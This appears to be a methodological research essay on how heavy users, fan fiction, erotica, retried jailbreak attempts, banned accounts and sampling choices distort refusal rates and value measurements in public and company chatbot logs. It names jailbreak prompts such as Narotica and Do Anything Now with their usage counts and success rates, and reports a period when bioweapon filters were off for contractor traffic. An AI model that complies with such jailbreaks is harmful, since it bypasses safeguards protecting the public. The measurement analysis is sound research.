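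Mireshghallah and colleagues' 6.3% comes from 5,000 conversations, after they had removed those whose first 20 characters duplicated another's. It should be closer to a per-user rate, and it is lower than Gupta and colleagues' figure, as expected if heavy users ask for more erotica. But 14.0% of the same sample was fandom material, while Gupta and colleagues found only 7.1% fiction of any kind in a sample with one conversation per user. Fandom includes discussion as well as stories, which may explain some of this difference, but the sampling may explain more. If Mireshghallah and colleagues drew conversations at random and then kept one per address, heavy users were still more likely than others to be in the sample. It is unclear from their description which step came first.

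GPT-4 found sexual material in about 38% of role-play conversations, 25% of story writing and 43% of jailbreak attempts, but in only about 1% of summaries.

### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues found that 0.4% of ChatGPT messages between May 2024 and June 2025 fell under Games and Role Play and 1.9% under Relationships and Personal Reflection. They contrast this with a ranking by Zao-Sanders (2025), compiled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. They consider that ranking unrepresentative, which is reasonable because people write posts about uses they find remarkable.

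The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each, so their percentages are closer to shares of conversations than to shares of messages. A role-play with 500 messages was as likely to be selected as a single question. If role-play made up 0.4% of conversations, and those conversations were on average ten times as long as others, they would contain almost 4% of messages.

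The sample covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans and excludes business and education plans. It also leaves out

- people who opted out of having their messages used for training;
- people who gave their age as under 18;
- people who were not logged in;
- deleted conversations, and everything from deactivated or banned accounts.

Several of these exclusions could lower the share of sexual content. People who write erotica have more reason than most to delete it or opt out of training, and some may lose their accounts over it. Young users may do more role-play than adults. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the combined effect is.

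In June 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. Even 0.4% of that is over 10 million messages a day, roughly four times the number of turns in the first full edition of WildChat.

OpenAI's figures also imply that fiction made up at most about 4% to 6% of all messages in its sample. Writing fell from 36% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and about two thirds of it was editing, translating or summarising text. The rest was personal writing and fiction, and fiction was the less common of the two, so it was at most about a sixth of Writing. This limit is far below the 34% in WildChat but not far below the 7.1% that remains there when only one conversation per user is counted. The few hundred people who wrote most of WildChat's fiction may account for most of the gap.

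### What "overrepresented" means

Researchers often say that public logs overrepresent sexual content, but that depends on what the logs are compared with. The obvious comparison is with the companies' own reports, which Gupta and colleagues distrust. They point out that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although journalists and researchers have documented plenty of it. They allow that the companies may have counted it under a broad category such as content creation, but add that companies have little financial reason to be open about it.

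The other explanation, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, is that WildChat attracts this use because it is free and anonymous. Zhao and colleagues add that people shared the link on Reddit forums, which may have brought in users from particular communities. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that people may have written erotica or tried jailbreaks through WildChat so that OpenAI would not ban their own network addresses.

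Both explanations can be true, and Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison gives some support to each. They assigned each conversation only one topic, which probably put much of WildChat's erotica under creative writing. A company that used the same rule could publish a low figure for adult content in good faith. But creative writing was more than twice as common in WildChat as in Copilot, and the labels can't explain that difference because they were the same for both.

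OpenAI has already published data for a better test. Chatterji and colleagues ran their classifiers on 100,000 WildChat messages and released the results, so the shares of Write Fiction and of Games and Role Play can be compared with those for ChatGPT. If the shares are much higher in WildChat, the gap comes from the users or from OpenAI's exclusions, but if they are similar, it comes mostly from differences in labels and units. The comparison can't explain the gap for sexual content, because the classifiers have no separate category for it.

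That would require OpenAI to run a sexual-content classifier, perhaps its own moderation filter, on a sample of ChatGPT conversations and publish the rate with and without deleted conversations and banned accounts. A much higher rate with them included would support Gupta and colleagues' suspicion that the published sample misses sexual use. To test the effect of anonymity, OpenAI could compare people who use ChatGPT without logging in with those who log in. The researchers' dataset has included messages from logged-out users since March 2025, though this study excluded them. More sexual content among logged-out users would fit the view that anonymity attracts it, although these users may differ from account holders in other ways.

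ChatGPT is also only one possible standard of comparison. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, has more than 20 million monthly users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined how people use it, partly through Reddit posts, and found that some users complained that characters steered conversations towards sex without being asked. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common, after the company had restricted what its chatbots could write. Reddit posts can't show how common either experience is, but they suggest that a log's sexual content depends on what the service permits as well as on what people want. WildChat could overrepresent sexual content compared with ChatGPT and underrepresent it compared with all chatbot conversations.

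### Values voiced by a character

Fiction also complicates studies of the values a model expresses. In the *Persona 4* request, the user asked for one character to be manipulative, arrogant and extremely protective of the other. GPT-4 wrote a scene in which this character smiles wickedly and tells her friends that they could never understand the couple's bond. A classifier given only the answer might record loyalty and dominance as values the model expressed, even though the user had requested both.

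If another user asked for the same two characters as gentle pacifists, the model would probably write that too. A value that changes with the user's request is evidence of what the user asked for. To learn about the model, a researcher needs something that stays the same across many different requests or appears unprompted.

Fiction contains some evidence of that kind, because users leave parts of the story for the model to fill in. GPT-3.5 completed one of the unfinished prompts about a character in labour with supportive friends, paramedics and a healthy baby, none of which the user had written into the ending. This could reflect a preference for kindness and safety, or just the way such stories usually end. Giving the model unfinished stories from many genres, including bleak ones, would help distinguish these explanations. Refusals and warnings that interrupt the story are much better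 evidence, because the model is no longer speaking as the character.

Characters can also express boundary-related values. Suppose a user has the model play a guard who turns down a bribe, and restarts the scene a thousand times. The log gains a thousand conversations in which an answer expresses integrity and sets a limit, although the model has not refused any of the user's requests. If the guard is corrupt instead, those thousand conversations lower the share of logged conversations that express these values.

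## Jailbreak attempts and repeated tries

People who restart a story often want another version of what the model wrote, while others restart because the model refused. In either case, a log may contain fifty copies of a prompt, but each copy adds a refusal only if the model keeps refusing.

### What counts as a jailbreak attempt

Jailbreak attempts differ from plain harmful requests, in which the user asks for something forbidden without trying to get around the model's limits. They also differ from harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Paid safety testing, or red teaming, is harder to distinguish because testers send real jailbreak prompts to find weaknesses on the developer's behalf. Anthropic uses both its own staff and outsiders for this work, which includes testing for jailbreaks.

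Some cases are less clear:

| Case | Is it a jailbreak attempt? |
|---|---|
| A novelist rewords a request for a gory scene after the model declines | Yes, if the developer trained the model to refuse gore, however innocent the novel |
| A user rephrases a harmless question because the model misread it | No, because the developer never wanted the model to refuse it |
| Someone pastes a well-known jailbreak prompt and then asks for a joke | Doubtful, because the user may only be curious whether the prompt works |
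| Someone sends the same forbidden question ten times, word for word | The first is a plain harmful request, but the later ones are attempts if the user hopes to get an answer by chance |
| A contractor sends a jailbreak prompt as part of a paid test | Yes, but it belongs in a separate count because it is no evidence of what the public wants |

The novelist and the misread question are based on replies to a British survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). The identical questions matter for counting because a model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. A reader cannot tell the user's purpose from any one of the ten conversations alone.

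Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled 2,224,629 public conversations, about nine tenths of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They define jailbreaking as any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. In practice they used toxicity scores, counting a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. They found 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together 5.0% of the conversations.

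The written definition excludes failed jailbreaks. The scoring rule, like the filter rule for LMSYS-Chat-1M, wrongly counts crude wording as an attempt and misses polite attempts. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than other conversations, and concluded that users are limited to a certain level of sophistication. But they selected conversations for toxic wording, so the result may only show that rude and sexual messages are about as complex as others.

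Where a conversation took place doesn't establish its purpose either. The pool included 78,449 conversations from red-teaming events at two DEF CON hacker conferences. Creo and colleagues read a sample from these events and from ShareGPT and found that most of the sampled conversations were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general knowledge questions, for example, or finding out what the system could do.

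### Seven known prompts in WildChat

The seven jailbreak prompts that Zhao and colleagues counted differed greatly in how many people used them and how often. The figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how well such prompts work now. Each IP address counts as one user, and the two per-user columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Answers flagged as toxic | Flagged answers per user |
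|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% | 11.4 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% | 0.7 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% | 3.9 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% | 6.6 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% | 4.4 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% | 1.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% | 4.3 |

Narotica is the most used of these jailbreak prompts, with 40% of all uses, but Do Anything Now had two and a half times as many users.

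Users sent the seven prompts 9,845 times. The prompts appeared in at most about 0.95% of WildChat's conversations, since some conversations may have contained several. They came from between 531 and 1,297 addresses, or 0.3% to 0.6% of those in the log. The exact number is unknown because one address may have sent more than one of the prompts.

As a count of all jailbreak attempts, 9,845 is a minimum, because it leaves out every other prompt.

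Zhao and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of answers that either Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation filter flagged. An answer that neither tool flagged could be a refusal, a harmless reply, or forbidden information in polite language. This ambiguity probably matters most for Do Anything Now, a general-purpose prompt whose users may have wanted political opinions or predictions that neither tool is designed to detect. Its 15.83% success rate may therefore understate how often users got what they wanted. Prompts for erotica, by contrast, ask for text that the tools are designed to detect. The success rate can also be too high, for example when a tool flags a refusal that repeats the user's obscene words.

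The rates also combine answers from before and after OpenAI's June 2023 update, when toxic answers became rarer. A prompt people used mainly in spring 2023 would therefore look more effective than an equally good one from 2024.

About 52% of the answers to the seven prompts were flagged, leaving about 4,750 unflagged. Even if all of these were refusals, they would appear in at most 0.46% of WildChat conversations.

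### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, regardless of what happened before, and the user stops at the first success. The probability of needing exactly k tries is (1 − s)^(k−1) × s, and the averages are

tries per user = 1 / s

refusals per user = (1 − s) / s

With s at 15.83%, the figure for Do Anything Now, a user makes 6.3 tries on average and meets 5.3 refusals.

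If each try is a new conversation, each appears separately in the log. Suppose 1,000 people have one conversation each and are never refused, while ten others keep trying in this way. The ten add about 63 conversations, 53 of which end in refusal, so the per-conversation refusal rate is 5.0%. If they had each given up after one try, the rate would be 0.8%, even though the model is equally strict and the same number of people ask for something forbidden.

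Retrying a prompt gives it more weight in the log, including in any count of the values the model expresses. It does not change the refusal rate for that prompt, since 5.3 refusals in 6.3 tries is still 84%. Retries within a single conversation don't give the prompt more weight in a per-conversation rate.

The WildChat counts provide a test of whether people stop at their first success. If everyone did, each user would have exactly one success, and the last column of the table would be 1.0 for every prompt, even if some users had much better odds than others. For Narotica, the figure is 11.4. With s at 61.82%, the formula predicts 1.6 uses per user, but the actual average was 18.5. About 341 uses would have been enough to give all 211 users one success each, which leaves more than 3,500 uses unexplained.

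Most repeat uses of Narotica must therefore have come after the prompt had already worked. The prompt sets up an interactive erotic story, so users had a reason to paste it in again for each new story. Some users may have started over because the first flagged answer disappointed them, as some of the fan-fiction writers in Gupta and colleagues' study seem to have done. These users would still have been retrying after an answer rather than a refusal.

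Shared addresses can't explain the gap unless an average of eleven people used the prompt from each one. But a few extremely active users could be raising the average of 18.5 uses. The count may also include follow-up messages. Each of WildChat's original turn records includes the earlier messages, so a search of them would find the prompt again at every later turn. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they counted turns or conversations. If they counted turns, the average may reflect people continuing long stories more than starting new ones.

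Do Anything Now was used less than the formula predicts, 4.4 times per user instead of 6.3. It was tried from 531 addresses and produced about 370 flagged answers, so at least 160 addresses never received one. Some of these people presumably gave up, and others may have got what they wanted without triggering either tool. The predicted average would fall to 4.4 if everyone gave up after seven failures, but many other mixtures of persistent and casual users would give the same average. Retrying after refusals could explain most of the repetition for this prompt. With the other six, users on average kept using a prompt after it had worked.

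### How many people try

Grosse and Ebert used a survey to count people who attempt jailbreaks, instead of conversations that contain attempts. They recruited 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, in a sample close to representative for age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed replies from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 42% of those who answered the question said a chatbot had refused a task. Asked whether they had ever tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, 13.7% said once and 14.0% said several times. These 231 people were about two thirds of those who had been refused. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for specific information were about equally common motives.

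The combined 28% is far above the share of WildChat addresses that used one of the seven known prompts, but the two figures measure very different behaviour. The survey covers attempts on any chatbot, in any wording, and includes people who only wanted to correct a misunderstanding. Someone who made two attempts in 500 conversations counts fully in the survey, although those attempts are 0.4% of their conversations. The replies also depend on people's memory and willingness to admit what they did.

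Half of the respondents who had tried to get round a refusal had tried only once, so probably only a minority retry persistently. However, respondents weren't asked how many times they meant by "several".

### What the companies publish

No major chatbot company appears to have published what share of its conversations or users involve jailbreak attempts. The closest recent figures come from the outside studies of Claude in spring 2026, where Anthropic redacted or removed categories that made up 3% to 4.3% of conversations.

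The true share of jailbreak attempts could be higher or lower. The withheld categories described ways of getting round the safeguards, so failed attempts may have ended up in the categories that Anthropic released. But Anthropic warns that the category descriptions tend to overstate problems, so the withheld categories may contain many milder conversations.

Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans (Anthropic, 2025) for the second half of 2024, 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million (Anthropic, 2026) for the second half. In July 2026, it reported 11.4 million (Anthropic, 2026) for the first half of that year, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

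Anthropic doesn't divide these bans by reason or give the total number of accounts. In the two earlier reports, it mentions only violations of its usage policy, while in the two from 2026 it also includes violations of its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. The increase may therefore have little to do with jailbreaks. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, about one for every 29 bans. The number may be this low because many accounts belonged to automated networks, or because some people opened a new account instead of appealing. One person can lose several accounts this way, which is another reason not to read 11.4 million as a number of people.

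### Banned accounts and blocked messages

Bans also remove data from studies of ordinary use. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts from their main ChatGPT sample and from two further samples drawn from about 130,000 users. One of those two samples limits each person to six messages and would have been a good source for per-user rates if it had included banned accounts. The exclusion applies to the whole account, so it removes a banned user's recipes and homework along with any jailbreak attempts. Anthropic also acts against whole accounts and finds violations through automatic detection and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

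Persistent users are the most likely to disappear from the data when a company excludes banned accounts. Suppose the company reviews accounts at the end of each month, and each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5% chance of leading to a ban. Someone who tried once has a 5% chance of being banned, and someone who tried 40 times has an 87% chance. If 100 people tried once and ten people tried 40 times, the service received 500 attempts. Excluding banned accounts leaves about 146 attempts on average, so the number of attempts falls by 71% while the number of people falls by 12%. A researcher who saw only the remaining accounts would conclude that people rarely try more than once or twice.

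The date on which banned users are excluded can also create a false trend. OpenAI's main sample runs from May 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, OpenAI had had more than a year to ban a user who attempted jailbreaks in the first month, but at most a few weeks to ban one who started in the last month. If OpenAI checked for bans only at the end, attempts would seem to become more common over the year even if their true rate never changed. WildChat doesn't have this problem because it had no accounts to ban.

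A filter can also block a message before the model answers it. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 199 people noticed a refusal because the chatbot showed its policy, and 47 because they got an error. If a company samples only completed exchanges, the sample omits any attempts its filter blocked, even though those users experienced a refusal.

Conversations are sometimes saved without a record that a filter would have flagged them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case, based on a risk report Anthropic published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so a count based on that log would have found nothing.

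Anthropic later had a model read every message people had sent on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red teaming, and 62, or about 5%, from other work. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. A researcher who treated this traffic as ordinary use would add thousands of heavy users to the log and could easily mistake paid tests for public interest in biological weapons.

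## How this traffic changes measured refusals and boundary-related values

Studies of the values a chatbot expresses also count conversations, so their samples can include retried jailbreaks, erotic stories and routine scripts alongside ordinary use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this kind for Claude, used Clio to analyse a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans from 18 to 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 91% of them.

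### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

The study covers only conversations that call for judgement. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each conversation from 1, where the question has a verifiable answer, to 4, where the answer depends entirely on personal preferences. Debugging a function is a 2, and planning a trip to Italy is a 3. Huang and colleagues kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0% of those rated.

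Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in the model's answers, using one to four words for each. A value here is any normative consideration that appears to guide an answer, whether the model states it or shows it through its choices. This produced 3,307 different values, averaging 4.0 mentions per conversation. The most common were "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%).

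Claude also labelled how the model responded to the user's values. It found strong support in 28.2% of conversations, strong resistance in 3.0% and mild resistance in 2.4%. In 35.7% there were no user values to respond to. Mild resistance means the model gently steers the user elsewhere, for example towards more ethical marketing, while strong resistance means it openly opposes the user's values. Under the instructions, a conversation also counted as strong resistance if the model refused a request or declined to answer at any point.

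The 3.0% is therefore related to a refusal rate, but it includes conversations in which the model argued with the user and still helped, and it can miss refusals. In one of the paper's worked examples, from WildChat, a user pressed ChatGPT to write that Islam forbids currency trading. ChatGPT declined to take a side both times, but its response was labeled neutral acknowledgment.

Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and agreed with the response label in 90.0% of them. If those 80 resembled the main sample, only two or three contained strong resistance, so the check provides little evidence about how accurate the strong resistance label is.

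The study doesn't report how many users are behind any of its results. The sampling appendix gives the number of conversations, the share rated subjective and the dates for each sample, but no number of accounts. The privacy system returned only totals, and Huang and colleagues could normally compare just two attributes at a time. To study user values, AI values and response types together, they had to draw another 1.5 million conversations, split them by response type and run the extraction separately on each part. Readers can't reweight the published tables so that each user counts once.

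### One set of conversations, several rates

The model strongly resisted in 3.0% of the 308,210 conversations that the filter kept, or about 9,250. If the 391,790 removed conversations contained no resistance, the rate for all 700,000 would be 1.3%. The true rate is probably higher, because some forbidden questions have verifiable answers. For example, the filter could classify a request for the ingredients of a poison as objective and remove it along with the model's refusal. If the model resisted in 0.5% of the removed conversations, the overall rate would be 1.6%.

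The rate of strong resistance is 4.7% when the denominator is narrowed further, to conversations in which the user expressed or implied some value. All these rates count the same 9,250 conversations, apart from the assumed extra ones.

Some researchers filter out refusals. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from 478,498 English WildChat conversations and excluded immediate refusals, along with conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. It then sampled 100,000 of the rest. This makes sense for a study of other failures, but a refusal rate calculated from that sample would be far below the rate in WildChat as a whole.

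The mix of tasks also affects the overall rate of strong resistance. In the main Claude sample, the model strongly resisted in 9.4% of creative-writing conversations and 0.7% of software conversations. If 10% of all conversations moved from software to creative writing and the rate for each task stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by almost 0.9 percentage points.

Such differences can obscure how models compare on similar tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet strongly resisted in 10.5% of creative-writing conversations, slightly more than the main sample, but its overall rate of 2.1% was lower than the main sample's. Claude 3 Opus had an overall rate of 9.5%, and Huang and colleagues describe it as more "values-laden" even when they compare similar tasks. Its rate of support in creative writing fits that description, but it strongly resisted less often than the main sample in both tasks they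 matched, with rates of 7.9% in creative writing and zero in software.

Creative writing made up 15.3% of Opus's conversations, which accounts for only about 1.2 of the 9.5 points, so most of Opus's resistance must have come from other tasks. The Opus sample was also small, with 9,218 subjective conversations, of which about 880 showed strong resistance. The published totals can't rule out that a few dozen persistent users supplied most of those.

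*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences and values shifted substantially between deployment contexts, especially on more subjective matters. The researchers had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of outcomes in five contexts. Because the researchers set the questions, heavy users could not affect the result. In a log, however, a change in the mix of contexts can look like a change in the model.

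### Kinds of boundary-related value

Huang and colleagues found that two boundary-related values, "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention", were strongly associated with resistance. Users in these conversations disproportionately expressed values such as "rule-breaking", "moral nihilism" and "unrestricted expression", usually while asking for harmful, explicit or unethical content.

The value "healthy boundaries" comes up disproportionately when people ask for relationship advice, where the model may suggest that someone set limits with a partner or parent. The model isn't refusing anything when it gives this advice, but a researcher who searched the list of values for the word "boundaries" would count it together with refusals. Someone who asks about the same difficult relationship every day could then raise the count without making any forbidden requests.

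Other values are harder to classify. "Responsible gambling" had about 490 times greater odds of appearing with mild resistance than with other responses, presumably because the model helps with betting questions while urging caution. "Legal compliance" appears disproportionately with resistance, reframing and neutral answers. These values count as boundary-related if the model limited its own help, which can't be determined from their names alone.

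The study's "Protective" category is too broad to measure boundaries. It includes patient wellbeing and child safety, which a model can express while helping fully. Protective values make up 13.9% of all value mentions, or about 171,000 mentions at an average of 4.0 value mentions per conversation. Even if each of the 16,600 conversations with mild or strong resistance contained four values, all of them protective, those conversations would account for only 39% of the protective mentions.

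Huang and colleagues also ran a narrower version of the extraction that recorded only values the model stated outright. They found at least one in 91% of conversations with strong resistance, compared with 37% of those with no user values. Models often give a reason when they refuse, but rarely explain their principles when they help with a task such as a cover letter. Refusals, and any users who provoke many of them, therefore have more influence on a list of stated values than on the main list.

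The researchers suggest that the model's core priorities may show more clearly when users pressure it. These exchanges do show how the model responds to pressure, but how often those responses appear depends on how often users apply it.

### Rare values and likely jailbreaks

Values that Anthropic did not want Claude to express, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation", are near the bottom of the list. Each appeared less than 0.16% of the time, and most about 0.01%. If these are shares of conversations, as in the paper's table of common values, 0.01% is about 31 conversations.

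*Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the study, calls jailbreaks the most likely explanation for these values. Huang and colleagues found that particular tasks recurred among them, and passed possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams. The explanation is plausible, but nobody on the study read the conversations. Fiction could also explain the values, because a classifier can attribute a character's values to the model.

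A value with 31 conversations could be on the list because of very few people, even though Clio requires a minimum number of accounts. The same is true of many harmless values, since three quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

If these conversations were successful jailbreaks, they lower the measured refusal rate, whereas refused attempts raise it. The model complied, so they add to the total number of conversations without adding a refusal.

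### Refusal rates in the public logs

Refusal rates for other models in public logs vary even more than the rates for Claude. The most detailed source, *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), tests whether a refusal makes people leave a conversation. It uses 354,127 English conversations with 15 models from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M. A language model classified answers as refusals or not, with a second classifier, WildGuard, as a fallback.

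*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sampled conversation turns from both logs, grouped the model's answers by meaning and looked for a group of refusals. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched 450 selected WildChat conversations about programming for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to".

| Log | Measured by | Rate | Unit |
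|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | Under 1% | Sampled answers |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | About 2.5% | Sampled answers |
| WildChat-4.8M, general traffic | Kireyev | 1.9% to 5.7%, by model | Answers |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Kireyev | 6.3% (Vicuna-33B) to 21.8% (Llama-2-13b-chat) | Answers |
| WildChat, programming | *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* | 30.7% | Selected conversations |
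| Claude.ai | Huang and colleagues | 3.0%, strong resistance | Subjective conversations |

The 30.7% is so high because it includes statements about what the model can do. These statements appeared in 62.9% of programming conversations in which users expected non-text output, such as an image. Those users ran into a technical limit, which can happen without a harmful request.

Two refusal classifiers can differ by more than the lower of their two refusal rates. Kireyev's two classifiers agreed on 89% of first answers. Of 7,348 risky GPT-4o-mini conversations in general WildChat traffic, 978 (13.3%) count as refusals under the main labels, but only 339 (4.6%) do under WildGuard alone.

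None of these sources gives a refusal rate per user. Kireyev grouped the WildChat conversations by hashed IP address to calculate margins of error, but reported refusals only as shares of answers or conversations.

### Testing the claim that heavy users inflate refusals

The claim that unusual traffic makes refusals and boundary-related values look too common depends on four premises: heavy users supply many of the conversations, they make adversarial requests more often than other users do, the model refuses those requests, and its refusals express boundary-related values.

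In WildChat, a few hundred people wrote most of the fiction, so the premise about volume holds there. In Kireyev's samples, the share of conversations from addresses that appear more than once ranges from 34% to 96%. In the sample with the highest share, 1,017 addresses supplied 20,690 conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, an average of about 20 each. That sample includes only conversations that open with a risky message, defined as one that scores above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation filter. No such figures exist for the Claude sample.

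Kireyev did not test whether heavy users send risky messages more often, but his counts make it possible to check. His general sample for GPT-4o-mini has 15,320 conversations from 6,813 addresses. Of these conversations, 7,348 (48%) opened with a risky message, and they came from only 1,796 addresses. Even if every conversation from those addresses had opened with a risky message, the average risky share per address would be only 26% (1,796 of 6,813), because the other addresses had none. The share across all conversations was 48%, so heavier users must have opened with risky messages more often.

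The same calculation for GPT-4o gives an average of at most 37% per address, compared with 39% per conversation. The difference is in the same direction but may be small. Many love scenes and crime stories would also score above 0.01, so this is weak evidence about jailbreaks. On Microsoft's Copilot, adult topics were less common among the most active users.

Models refuse risky requests much less reliably than the claim implies. In that sample, GPT-4o-mini refused in its first answer in 13% of risky conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. Even among messages with the highest moderation scores, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version refused 42%, and the January 2024 version refused 26%.

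The makeup of a sample can greatly change these rates. GPT-4.1-mini refused 1.8% of the risky conversations in Kireyev's general sample and 14.5% in his larger sample of risky messages, although both samples covered the same model version and months. In another sample, the refusal rate of one GPT-4 version rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Since the model had not changed, the most likely cause is a change in what people asked or in who was asking.

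Repetition may be part of the cause. Kireyev paired refused conversations with answered ones that opened with nearly the same prompt. In the three largest samples of risky messages, both conversations came from the same address in 77% to 84% of the pairs. People had clearly sent similar prompts in several conversations, though the pairing doesn't show whether the refusal came first. One prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered once. One person may have retried until the model answered, or ten different people may have sent the same prompt.

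Huang and colleagues support the last premise, that refusals express boundary-related values, but only for Claude's ethical refusals. The premise fails when a model says that it can't open a file. It is also less certain for short refusals, because they leave little room to state a principle, though a classifier might still infer one. Half of GPT-3.5's refusals in one of Kireyev's samples had at most 62 characters.

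The conclusion follows only if all these premises hold for the same people. The WildChat writer who kept restarting one fan story, for example, was an extreme heavy user but probably lowered the refusal rate.

How much traffic would it take to distort the Claude figure? Suppose persistent users supply a share f of the conversations and meet strong resistance at rate q, while everyone else meets it at rate p. The measured rate is then

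p + f × (q − p)

If p is 1.5% and q is 80%, persistent users would need to supply 1.9% of conversations to bring the measured rate to 3.0%. If q is 30%, they would need to supply 5.3%. Either share is possible on Claude.ai, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to check.

### Traffic that lowers the rate

A group of users that meets less resistance than everyone else lowers the measured rate, however strange its requests may be.

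Routine scripts are the clearest example, because a model seldom has a reason to refuse to sort job advertisements or translate recipes. The subjectivity filter in *Values in the Wild* weakens this effect by removing much, but not all, of the factual and technical work. In another of the paper's worked examples, a WildChat user shortens the titles of products such as artificial fruit. This conversation passed the filter, and the extraction recorded helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

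A script that rewrote titles all day could therefore be included in the 308,210 conversations and raise the frequency of the most common values. If scripts supplied 100,000 of those conversations and never met resistance, the resistance rate for the rest would be 4.4% instead of 3.0%. The 100,000 figure is an assumption, but the example shows that removing unusual traffic from a log can make refusals look more common.

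Sexual content can also lower the refusal rate. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, people used Vicuna-33B for erotic writing much more than they used Vicuna-13B. Kireyev found that 34% of conversations with the larger model opened with a risky message, compared with 10% for the smaller one. Yet the larger model refused in 6.3% of its answers and the smaller one in 9.5%. Among risky conversations alone, the rates were 7.7% and 24.3%. The larger model may have been more permissive, or its users may have found prompts that avoided refusals.

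A jailbreak prompt that usually works can still raise the measured refusal rate. For example, if the model refuses 3% of other requests and 10% of those that use the prompt, including the jailbreak attempts raises the average. They lower it only if the model refuses them less often than it refuses other requests.

Excluding banned accounts usually lowers the measured rates of refusals and boundary-related values. Huang and colleagues don't say whether their sample included accounts that Anthropic later banned. If it didn't, their 3.0% figure understates how often the model resisted that week.

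The table gives the direction in which each kind of traffic moves a per-conversation rate, compared with the same log without it.

| Traffic | Refusals | Boundary-related values |
|---|---|---|
| One refused request repeated in new conversations | Up | Up, if the model gives ethical reasons |
| Retries after a refusal in the same conversation | No change | Little change |
| Jailbreak prompts that often fail | Up | Up |
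| Jailbreak prompts that almost always work | Down | Down; values such as "dominance" may rise |
| Erotica and role-play that the model accepts | Down | Down, unless a character voices them |
| Routine scripted work, riddles and greetings | Down | Down |
| Tests of what a model will refuse | Up | Up |
| Repeated requests for relationship advice | Usually down | Down, but up if "healthy boundaries" counts |

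Together, these kinds of traffic could raise or lower measured refusals and boundary-related values, depending on how much of each a log contains. In WildChat, heavy users sent more risky messages, but many of these users were writing stories that the model accepted. Scripts supplied a large share of the later traffic.

### Why the associations look more certain than they are

Heavy users also affect the associations between values and situations. To find out which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues built a table with values as rows and tasks as columns, and calculated an adjusted Pearson residual for each cell:

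residual = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p_row) × (1 − p_col))

O is the number of times the value and the task occurred together. E is the number expected if they were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. The terms p_row and p_col are the shares of all observations in that row and that column. If the value and the task are unrelated and every observation is independent, the residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

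With 3,307 values to test, some residuals would pass the usual threshold of about 2 by chance. Huang and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and required a residual of at least 4.33. The link between "historical accuracy" and the analysis of controversial historical events has a residual of 24.55.

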